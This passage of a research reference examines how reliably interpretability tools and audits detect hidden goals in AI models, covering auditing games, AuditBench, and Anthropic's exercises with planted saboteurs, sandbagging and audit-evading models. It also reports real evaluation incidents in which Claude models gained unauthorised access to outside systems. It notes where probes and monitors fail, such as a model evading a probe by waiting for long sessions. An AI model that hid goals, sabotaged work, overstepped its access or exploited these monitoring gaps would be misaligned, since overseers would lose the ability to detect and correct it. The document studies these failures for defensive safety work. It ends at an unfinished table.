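To win, a team had to find the common cause, which was that the model exploits known errors in reward models, and not just notice the chocolate. Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives an exact 95% interval of 19% to 99% for the success rate. That interval reflects only differences between teams. All four investigated the same model, so the game is a single trial for estimating how many hidden goals auditors would find.

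AI agents can repeat the auditing game without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an Anthropic post from 2025, reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were crucial to winning. According to the post, the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated the result.

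The search engine may not help with real models, because a real hidden goal may not come from a few incriminating documents that someone can look up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran the game again with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English and had been trained only on generic text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with this tool and no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Without the autoencoders, they won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't help. They had features for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the quirks.

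This is some of the best evidence that an interpretability tool can help find a hidden objective, but two features of the set-up made the search easier than a real one would be. The researchers read activations from the layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned particular quirks but never the reward models behind them. In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand which layer to read. The model's training data also included a named description of its flaw, and the Oxford study appeared by name in some of the tool's output. A goal that arises by itself may have no such description in the training data.

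If ten agents, each with a 13% success rate, worked independently, the chance that at least one found the objective would be 75%. But most of the ten reports would be wrong, and the auditors would have to recognise the right one. In the game, a grader who knows the answer does this for them.

### A benchmark of 56 models

One test model can't show how results vary from flaw to flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either demonstrations of it or documents describing it, and combined these with two ways of training the model not to confess. The stronger concealment training penalised confessions,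 while the weaker one only gave examples of discreet answers.

An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool was a behavioural one, in which a second model writes many varied text openings and the test model continues them.

White-box tools, which read or alter the model's activations, helped only on the easiest models:

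| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Concealment training | Effect of white-box tools on the success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Almost none (about 34% with or without them) |
| Documents | Stronger | Down by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | Down by 3.8 points |

A tool can mislead the agent. For example, steering a model towards honesty made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the tool worked but the agent didn't understand it. On the model that fakes coding solutions, sparse autoencoders showed features for competitive programming problems, and the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles.

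Interpretability tools sometimes helped. On one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders, compared with 1 of 16 by conversation. But it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with each of two behavioural tools.

The 35.5% figure comes from 896 runs on just 14 behaviours, some of which are far easier to find than others. Using only conversation, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. The margin of error would be three points if the runs were independent trials, but about 25 points if all runs on a behaviour had the same outcome, because there would then be only 14 effective trials. The right margin for predicting success on new behaviours lies between the two.

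The scoring is also lenient. The agent submits ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues count a run as a success if any one of them is right, without penalising the wrong guesses. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but in a safety case someone would have to follow up all ten, and on a model with no hidden behaviour all ten would be false alarms.

### Anthropic's record with its own audits

AuditBench tests an agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built for research. A safety case needs to know how well the developer's own audit works, and Anthropic reported several trials of its methods in February 2026. It added one more in April:

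| Test models | Auditing method | Result | Exact 95% limits on the success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One Haiku 3.5 model with a hidden objective | Human teams, with interpretability among the tools | Found by 3 of 4 teams | 19% to 99% for teams, on this model only |
| Sonnet 3.5 with ten different quirks | Behavioural | 7 of 10 found | 35% to 93% |
| Four subtly misaligned variants of Sonnet 4 | Behavioural | 4 of 4 rated worse than their baselines | At least 47% |
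| Three saboteurs based on Sonnet 4.5, and two benign models | Behavioural, with a human auditor | 3 of 3 found, neither benign model flagged | At least 37% |
| One model trained to evade auditing (April) | Alignment audit; Anthropic doesn't say whether it included interpretability | Missed | At most 95% |

(The limits are two-sided where the result is mixed and one-sided where every trial had the same outcome.)

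Most of this record is behavioural, so it can support Anthropic's audit as a whole but provides almost no evidence about the several person-weeks of interpretability work on Claude Opus 4.6. The only exercise in the table that clearly used interpretability had one test model.

The limits are wide because so few models were tested. An auditor that detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three one time in twenty. The false-alarm rate is even less certain, with an upper limit of 78%, because only two of the models were benign. Still, coin tosses would classify all five models correctly only 3% of the time. The exercise is therefore good evidence that the audit can tell saboteurs from benign models, but weak evidence about how often it would fail.

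The researchers gave the model its ten quirks through instructions in the system prompt rather than training. Anthropic says that the automated audit found seven of them "with no human participation", but the 2025 post says that a human must review the many suspicious transcripts the audit produces. The only one of the three missed quirks that Anthropic considers relevant to its sabotage scenarios was a form of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on research, which Anthropic says could pass for an ordinary lack of ability.

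The four Sonnet 4 variants were closer to a real case, because the researchers trained them with realistic versions of Anthropic's own training process. The audit rated each variant as less well aligned than a matching baseline model, but it would get all four comparisons right one time in sixteen by guessing. A brief manual review also found highly concerning deception in all four variants and, to a lesser degree, concerning behaviour in the four baselines. A developer auditing a new model has no matching baseline to compare it with.

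For the saboteur exercise in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three of the five models to damage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and did not try to teach them to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge all five models. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models.

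By itself, the automated agent identified only one of the three. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but thousands of milder problems obscured this evidence in its overall summary and average scores. The human found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The result therefore depends partly on one experienced person, and a different auditor might have missed something. The saboteurs were also easy to catch in some ways. One wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic. In another way the test was unusually hard, because even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs somewhat harder to distinguish.

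In the most recent exercise, the researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after repeated use with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, but Anthropic's monitoring of the model's actual work detected the bugs. Anthropic considers the audit's failure consistent with its general claim that the audit may miss behaviour that seldom or never occurs in the situations it covers. The result is a good argument for having several safeguards, and it also means that a safety case shouldn't use the audit's earlier successes to argue that rare behaviours are absent.

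The audit has also missed flaws that nobody planted, although these misses were not serious. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It pointed to mild misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught and suspected that there was more. Anthropic itself notes that a test in which the model runs a business, which was not designed to measure alignment, revealed mildly concerning behaviour that the main assessment would not have led it to expect.

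### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

Researchers can measure how probes perform when conditions change. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on activations from a small Llama model playing deceptive and honest roles. They then tested the probe on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging.

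They report the AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but a safety case needs the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. A rough conversion is possible by assuming that the scores of deceptive and honest examples follow two bell curves of equal width. The detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% is then Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| Test data | AUROC | Approximate detection rate at 1% false alarms |
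| --- | --- | --- |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 24% |
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 6% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 3% |

On the sandbagging data, such a probe would flag 3% of the deceptive answers and 1% of the honest ones, making it close to useless for monitoring. The real rates could be better or worse, since actual scores seldom follow bell curves exactly. Yoo and Skapars also removed examples that a judge model had labelled ambiguous, which a deployed probe would have to score.

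Probes trained directly on the three new datasets reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations did contain the information. The original probe had learned a direction that separated the role-playing examples but meant something different, or nothing, elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars recovered most of the loss by restricting the probe to 8 to 15 well-chosen directions, but they needed labelled examples from the new data to choose them. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider trading sets but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

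*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests that one reason for such failures is that deception takes different forms. Of the 2,000 probes it compared, the best single probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. The paper recommends that organisations match probes to the threats they expect. This is sensible for a company worried about, say, a sales assistant that misleads customers, but it helps less against a hidden goal, because nobody knows in advance which type of deception would serve that goal.

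Even a probe that did well on every dataset might be detecting something other than an intent to deceive. Yoo and Skapars trained their probe on role-play, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone. They have a similar doubt about the sleeper agent, which may be reacting to a trigger by reflex, much as an opossum plays dead, without any view of what its user believes. A detector that works on reflexes may fail on planned deception. A detector that fails on today's test models could still be useful, because it may detect planned deception but not reflexes.

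### Outside the tested range

Auditors have no scale for measuring how far natural hidden goals are from the planted ones they test on, so nobody can say whether a natural goal would be slightly harder to find or a hundred times harder. An engineer who predicts how a pump will behave at twice its highest tested speed at least knows how far outside the tested range that is.

AuditBench gives some idea of how much the results depend on the training method. Its 56 models are built from the same base model and the same set of 14 behaviours, but with different training methods. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination (training on documents, with weaker concealment training) and 22.2% on the hardest (training on demonstrations, with stronger concealment training). If changing the training method can more than halve the success rate, a developer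 has little basis for assuming that the rate would stay the same for a flaw that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

There are several reasons to expect planted flaws to be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually plant them by briefly training a model on a narrow set of examples, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of the model's representations. A flaw that grew gradually over the whole of training might be more diffuse. Researchers also choose flaws they can describe in a sentence and check for afterwards, and auditors from the same field are likely to think of the same ones.

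The test models are also weaker. Anthropic's exercises before April used models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, and the company says it has not fully repeated them on test models based on its most capable systems, which are the most likely to evade detection. Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of its April update, is significantly more capable than any model in those exercises.

Training also filters out some natural flaws. Anthropic's April update explains that training penalises visible misbehaviour, so a pattern that appears during training and survives is more likely to be careful or covert. Planted flaws usually skip this filter because researchers add them at the end of training. More generally, a model under training pressure may learn to defeat a tool its developers rely on, so a detection rate measured earlier may no longer hold.

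Test models may also understate how well audits find ordinary flaws. The same update notes that a flaw that never came up in training was never penalised, so the model may show it quite openly once something triggers it. A goal that affects behaviour in most situations also gives auditors many chances to notice it, whereas the April test model misbehaved only in rare ones. And many natural flaws involve no concealment, whereas AuditBench trained all its models not to confess. I still think test models are more likely to overstate the detection rate for the goals that matter most in a safety case, those that a capable model has kept hidden throughout training.

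Testing more models of the same kind would not show whether the results carry over to real ones. Suppose an audit finds 90% of the flaws that resemble those planted in its test models and 20% of other flaws, and that half of real flaws resemble the planted ones. It would then find 55% of real flaws. Planting a thousand more flaws of the same kind would give a very precise estimate of the 90%, but would not help estimate the 20% or the half, so a confidence interval from the test models covers only the 90%.

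### Evidence that would narrow the gap

Developers could learn more from the same effort by changing one thing at a time. In Anthropic's record, the model, the flaw and the auditing method all change between exercises, so nobody can tell why the April model was harder to detect. If researchers planted the same ten flaws in four successive generations of Claude and ran the same audit on each, they would see whether detection falls as models become more capable. As with running a simulation on several meshes, the trend might not continue at the next step, which here is the next generation of Claude, but a steady decline would still be a clear warning.

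Tests on deliberately flawed models should also vary how the flaws are introduced. The Sonnet 4 variants, which came from realistic versions of the production process, are better evidence about natural flaws than models whose flaws come from a system prompt. If detection rates held up across flaws introduced through system prompts, documents, demonstrations and realistic training, it would be more plausible that they hold for natural flaws too. The people who design the flaws should be independent of the people who build the tools. Each set of test models should include clean ones, and auditors would need to clear 29 clean models without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 10%.

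The most direct evidence would come from flaws that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trace the problem to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. The case shows that an interpretability tool can help explain a natural flaw in a leading model, but not that it can find one, because the odd behaviour was already obvious.

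Developers could turn such cases into proper tests by keeping the faulty version of a model whenever they discover a flaw by other means, and giving it to auditors who don't know what is wrong with it. Possible material for these tests is accumulating. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data in experimental scenarios, although no one had planted a flaw in them.

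A developer could also estimate the auditors' detection rate by counting how many of the flaws reported after release they had already found. Suppose auditors search a model before its release, and users and outside testers later report 20 flaws, 12 of which the auditors had found. The estimated detection rate is 60%, with an exact 95% interval from 36% to 81%. This estimate describes natural flaws in a current model, unlike the figures from test models. It would still be too optimistic if the flaws that auditors miss are also ones that users never notice, such as a well-hidden goal.

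## How much should an interpretability result change the overall safety conclusion?

Even if auditors knew exactly how often they find hidden goals, they would have evidence for only one claim in a safety case, and the decision to release a model depends on all the claims together. How much one result should change that decision depends partly on its role in the argument and partly on whether the other evidence could be wrong for the same reason.

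### Combining confidence in separate claims

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, whose conclusion holds only if all seven of its components do. One of the paper's two methods multiplies the confidence levels for the components, which is correct if the doubts about them are independent. The other adds up the doubts to get an upper limit on the doubt about the conclusion, which is valid even if the doubts aren't independent.

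If each of the seven components has 95% confidence, multiplying them gives 70% confidence in the conclusion, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 65%. By either method, reaching 95% for the conclusion takes about 99.3% for each component. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find this very hard, especially where a component is a judgement about the future, and a full safety case has many more components.

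If one of the seven claims is an interpretability claim with a confidence of 80%, confidence in the conclusion can't exceed 80%, however good the other six are. Interpretability can instead provide a second, separate argument for a claim that already has one. If the interpretability argument fails, the developer still has the original one. Barrett and colleagues mention such parallel arguments as a possible solution to the 99.3% problem.

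The strength of a claim is separate from the confidence in it. A forecaster may predict a sunny day and know from past records that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. Similarly, a developer might have little confidence in the strong claim that a model poses no cyber risk, but more confidence in the weaker claim that the chance of harm above a certain size is at most 1%.

Assurance 2.0 comes from the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who regard confidence as a degree of belief in the top claim, most naturally a probability. The developer also has to show that the argument is logically sound and search for "defeaters", which are specific reasons it might fail. For a search for hidden goals, one defeater would be that the goal was inactive in every context the researchers examined. A written list of defeaters shows whether the doubt left by a 90% confidence comes from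 twenty small gaps or from that one, which the percentage alone can't show.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) add that developers should consider how critical the decision is, as well as the system. Critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that methods used for everyday systems don't scale up to provide it.

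To estimate the probabilities for the components, Barrett and colleagues propose a panel of language models that play the experts in a Delphi process, a structured way of collecting expert estimates. They value this method mainly because others can reproduce it. But reproducible estimates aren't necessarily calibrated, and nobody has checked whether the panel's estimates are calibrated for claims about hidden goals.

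### Anthropic's breakdown of misalignment risk

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has the structure of such a calculation, but with words in place of most numbers. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. It considers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's systems, and divides the misalignment that could lead there into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, and unknown context-dependent misalignment only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

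risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent).

A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, collects the ratings:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
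| Unknown, context-dependent | Low expected harm, with no separate probability (Claim 4) | Included at left | Low (Claim 5) |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but it helps only if someone can measure its terms, and verbal ratings such as "very low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied.

The same problem arises inside Claim 3, where Anthropic combines four arguments about unknown pervasive misalignment. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" to have been produced by the training of these particular models, and "unlikely" given the alignment assessment. Anthropic concludes from all four that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

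Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, each starting from even odds. If the four arguments are independent, together they give a probability of 0.6%, but if they all rest on the same evidence, the probability stays at 15%. There is some overlap, because the argument from earlier models, according to the LessWrong post, assumes Anthropic would have detected severe pervasive misalignment if it had occurred.

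Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who have only the report can check its reasoning, but they can't measure how often a search would miss something.

An error bound on an interpretability search would affect the safety conclusion mainly through the last argument for Claim 3, the alignment assessment, by lowering the probability of pervasive misalignment. It would lower the probability of context-dependent misalignment less, because a search can easily miss it, and would not lower the probability of known misalignment, which is already high.

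A probe that monitors the model in use would affect a different part of the estimate, the share of harm that safeguards don't prevent. Here Anthropic relies on four steps: a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then limit the harm. If each step has a 90% probability given the previous ones, the probability that all four happen is 66%. A perfect probe would raise the probability of the detection step to 100% and that of all four to 73%.

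Some of the risk lies outside the table. Claim 7 covers pathways that Anthropic didn't think of, and Claim 8 covers misalignment that someone deliberately creates. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic rates the risk in Claim 8 as "low", so the overall rating couldn't be better than "low" even if all other risk vanished. A perfect search for goals that arise naturally would therefore not have changed the overall rating.

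A developer can also analyse a risk and then leave it out of the overall assessment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* praises Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview for discussing how misalignment might spread across a deployment, but finds no reference to this in the report's overall assessment. A search that finds no misalignment before release wouldn't cover misalignment that develops afterwards.

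### What a clean search is worth

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 5% probability that a model has a hidden goal, and the search raises a false alarm on 10% of models without one. Out of 10,000 such models, 500 would have a hidden goal, and 8,550 of the other 9,500 would pass the search.

If the search detects 90% of hidden goals, 50 of the 500 flawed models also pass, and the probability that a passing model has a hidden goal is 50 in 8,600, or 0.6%. If the detection rate is 37%, the lower 95% limit for an auditor who caught three out of three saboteurs, 315 flawed models pass and the probability rises to 315 in 8,865, or 3.6%.

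The lower limit is deliberately pessimistic. A reviewer who considered every detection rate equally likely before that exercise would expect a rate of 80% after it, and a clean result would then lower the probability from 5% to 1.2%.

The answer also depends on the starting probability of a hidden goal, for which there is no good source. Reviewers who disagree about that probability can still agree on how much a result changes the odds. A clean result divides the odds of a hidden goal by 9 if the search's detection rate is 90%, but by only 1.4 if it is 37%. A reviewer who starts at 50% therefore ends at 10% with the better search and 41% with the worse one.

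An alarm from the weaker search would shift the reviewer's estimate more than a clean result would. It would multiply the odds by 3.7, raising the probability from 5% to 16%, which would justify a closer look at the model. A poor search can therefore help find problems even if its clean results do almost nothing to rule them out.

To see the effect on Anthropic's total, suppose that known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment contribute 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to a total risk of 1, and that the search provides evidence only about the pervasive part. The better search lowers that part from 0.4 to 0.05, which lowers the total to 0.65. The weaker search lowers the total to 0.88. In this example, even a nearly ninefold reduction in one probability removes only about a third of the total risk.

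### When two pieces of evidence fail together

Suppose an interpretability search and a behavioural audit each detect 90% of hidden goals and have a false-alarm rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 1% of hidden goals, and two clean results lower the probability of a hidden goal from 5% to 0.065%.

Suppose that 5% of hidden goals defeat both methods, for example because they stay inactive in every context that either team examines, and that the other misses are independent. Each method still detects 90% of hidden goals when tested by itself, so neither team would notice the problem. But together the methods miss 5.3%, and two clean results lower the probability of a hidden goal only to 0.34%, five times as high as it would be if all misses were independent. Further tests with the same blind spot could never bring it below 0.26%, even if they raised no false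 alarms.

Developers could estimate the overlap by running both methods on the same test models. With 100 flawed models, they would expect about one joint miss if the methods were independent and about five in this example.

The most important shared assumption in Anthropic's August report is Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

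Suppose Anthropic is 90% sure of Claim 1, and that the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment is 0.5% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. The overall probability is then 1.45%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the case where Claim 1 is false. A clean interpretability search with a detection rate of 90% would lower the overall probability to 0.16%. But if the detection rate is 90% only for models that are bad at hiding things, and 37% for models that are good at it, the probability falls only to 0.76%. A developer who used 90% for both would understate the remaining risk by a factor of almost five.

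Evidence about a model's internals could be especially valuable when Claim 1 is false, because the model could then keep its goal out of its words and actions. The safety case therefore depends on the detection rate for models with strong covert capabilities, which is also the hardest detection rate to measure.

Even a large search can miss incidents if it leaves out some of the relevant transcripts, as happened recently at Anthropic. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and in July Anthropic reported three such incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident,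 which a second review of the original 141,000 transcripts could not have found.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the search works, but four successes support a detection rate of only at least 47%. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they may have been similar.

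Mowshowitz uses this episode to criticise the August report. Several of the report's claims assume that Anthropic would have noticed serious misbehaviour, yet it discovered these incidents only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. The delay is evidence against the assumption that Anthropic notices what its models do openly, but it is little evidence of their covert capabilities, because the models in these evaluations weren't necessarily hiding anything.

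### A ceiling on what evidence can support

Kaur proposes calculating in advance how much a test could prove. The "evidential ceiling" of a test is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, within a fixed budget. Suppose each trial produces a failure with probability *q*₁ if the risk is elevated and *q*₀ if it is acceptable. A clean result in *n* independent trials multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

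Λ = ((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))^*n*.

If one search with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by 1/9, as calculated earlier. If 520 prompts test for a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000 in a dangerous model and 1 in 2,000 in an acceptable one, and none produces it, the odds are multiplied by 0.77. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 such prompts to provide as much evidence as the one search.

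A search with a high detection rate may still justify only a small change in the safety conclusion. If a search raises an alarm on 90% of flawed models and 85% of unflawed ones, the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds that the model is flawed by only 0.67. Scoring or presenting the same raw results differently can't increase the maximum change they justify. A more readable account may help a reviewer understand the search, but it adds no new evidence.

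Kaur also connects the factor to the decision. If releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the starting odds are *O*₀, the developer should release only if

Λ ≤ 1 / (*L* × *O*₀).

A 5% probability is odds of 1 to 19, so if *L* is 100, a clean result has to multiply the odds by 0.19 or less. The search with a 90% detection rate gives a factor of 0.11, which is low enough, but the one with a 37% rate gives 0.7, which is not. If *L* is 1,000, the factor has to be 0.019 or less. Two independent searches with 90% detection meet this requirement with a factor of 0.012, but the two methods that share a 5% blind spot give 0.065 and fail. For a catastrophe, *L* could be far above 1,000, in which case a small shared blind spot matters more than any improvement in the separate detection rates.

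Kaur has worked out the ceiling in full only for clean benchmark results. Kaur expects someone could compute one for interpretability findings too, but says each type of evidence needs its own model of how the results arise, and leaves this to future work.

The number of test models limits how much a search for hidden goals can change the safety conclusion. If the search succeeds on all *N* test models, its miss rate could still be about 3/*N*, so researchers can justify dividing the odds of a hidden goal by at most about *N*/3. Justifying a factor of 100 would take about 300 test models, even if the results carried over to natural goals.

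Kaur raises the idea of adding up the ceilings of all the evidence in a safety case. A developer who stated more confidence than the total allows would then be making an unsound claim in a precise sense. But Kaur is not confident that this would work in real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments, and has no rule for combining different types of evidence.

One obstacle to such a rule is that several tests can fail for the same reason. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits how much all the affected tests can reveal together, so the limits of the individual tests can't be summed. Reading the model's internals might avoid this limit, but only if the strategy doesn't also change what the researchers see there.

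### How much weight interpretability deserves

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability won't become a highly reliable way to detect deception. He still wants developers to use it alongside other methods, because it adds a partly independent signal.

The arithmetic supports him if the signal is independent. After a behavioural audit with a 90% detection rate finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal is 0.58%. An independent interpretability search with a detection rate of 37% would lower it to 0.41% if it also found nothing. A second behavioural audit that detects 90% of all hidden goals, but only 10% of those the first audit missed, would leave it at 0.58%, because it would flag models with those missed goals no more often than it falsely flags clean models.

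There isn't much evidence that the signals are independent. In AuditBench, the white-box tools helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit anyway, which suggests that their misses overlap with those of other methods.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) objects to making internal evidence the test for deploying AI in health care, credit, hiring and criminal justice. It argues that society licenses surgeons through exams, supervision, liability and the power to withdraw the licence, without a theory of how surgeons think. It argues that an AI system should likewise get permission for a specific use, under conditions that include monitoring, a responsible party, a way to appeal and a way to revoke permission. If one required condition is missing, strength in the others can't make up for it.

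One clinical study found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal representations and how well the model's output reflected it. A model can represent a danger internally and still fail to warn the patient, so the internal finding alone is a poor guide to whether the system is safe to use.

This argument is strong where mistakes are visible and people can correct them, as when a hospital withdraws a diagnostic tool after a run of errors. The argument is weaker for a model that might copy itself out of a company's systems, because revoking permission afterwards may come too late. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They accept that inspecting internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, and that such evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. But they reject requiring it for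 every deployment or treating it as sufficient by itself.

Others think strong assurance is impossible without access to internals. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the theoretical research group Alignment Research Center, makes this argument about rare failures. It points out that current methods estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour by searching for inputs that cause it, and that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly enough. For a backdoor with a one-in-a-billion trigger, behavioural evidence can then provide almost no assurance, and only some knowledge of the mechanism could do much better.

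Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar argument from conventional engineering. Showing that a system meets its specification depends largely on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. They add that modern aircraft accidents have come from other errors, such as overlooking a hazard when setting the safety requirements. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers hadn't dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Complete knowledge of a model's internals wouldn't prevent that type of mistake.

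These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. If a safety case claims that a model gives harmful medical advice in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations, behavioural tests can support that claim and interpretability is optional. If it claims that the model has no hidden goal with a rare trigger, neither behavioural tests nor current interpretability tools can support that claim. Such a claim needs internal evidence, but that doesn't make the available evidence any stronger.

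When engineers can offer only weak assurance for one component, Bloomfield and Rushby advise adding another that compensates for it, such as a guard that checks the system's actions while it runs. If the concern is a hidden goal, the developer would restrict what the model can do and make the safety case depend mainly on those restrictions. An interpretability search that found no hidden goal would then be a supporting argument, and the case wouldn't fail if the search had missed one.

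## What should developers report, and when would a number mislead?

Developers could make interpretability evidence easier to weigh by reporting the same fields for every claim. The fields and tiers below are this reference's own proposal, and no developer or regulator has adopted them.

### Eight fields for each claim

The entries in this table describe an imaginary probe that watches a coding agent for deliberate sabotage:

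| Field | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity of interest | The share of sabotage sessions that the probe misses, and the share of honest sessions that it flags |
| Inputs and model version covered | Coding sessions in English, with the version released on 1 March |
| Discrepancy, and how the developer measured it | 6 of 300 sabotage sessions missed and 12 of 1,200 honest ones flagged, checked against a record of the planted bugs |
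| Type of bound (certified, estimated, judged or none) | Estimated |
| Sample and interval | Separate sessions with no shared templates; 95% intervals of 0.7% to 4.3% for misses and 0.5% to 1.7% for false alarms |
| Validation cases, and their distance from real use | Three test models trained to sabotage code; no natural cases |
| Known misses | All six were in sessions longer than 100,000 tokens |
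| Result that would have counted against the claim | An upper limit above 5% for misses, fixed before the test |

For an explanation, the discrepancy would be the difference between the effects it predicts and the effects measured. For a claim that a flaw is absent, it would be the share of known flaws that the same search misses.

The known misses can matter more than the overall rate. If 40 of the 300 sabotage sessions were longer than 100,000 tokens, the probe missed 15% of those. A model trying to avoid the probe could wait for a long session.

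The developer has to set the limit in the last field before seeing the data, because a team that picks it afterwards can describe almost any result as good enough.

One objection to such a form is that "80%" looks more precise than "likely" even if both come from the same hunch. This is a fair criticism of judged numbers, but developers can reduce the problem by labelling them as judged and giving a range, such as 70% to 90%. With estimated bounds, though, readers can often see imprecision that a verbal summary would hide. In February, Anthropic summed up its exercises with test models by saying that its methods "catch at least the large majority of concerning behaviors studied". That reasonably describes the sample, but one of those exercises found seven quirks out of ten, which is compatible with a detection rate from 35% to 93%.

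The hypothetical probe's interval applies only to sabotage by the three models it was tested on, so any summary that quotes the interval should also list the validation cases.

### Matching the demands to the decision

Filling in eight fields for every finding would waste researchers' time. The demands should depend on how much the safety case relies on the claim:

| Tier | Role in the safety case | What the developer reports |
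| --- | --- | --- |
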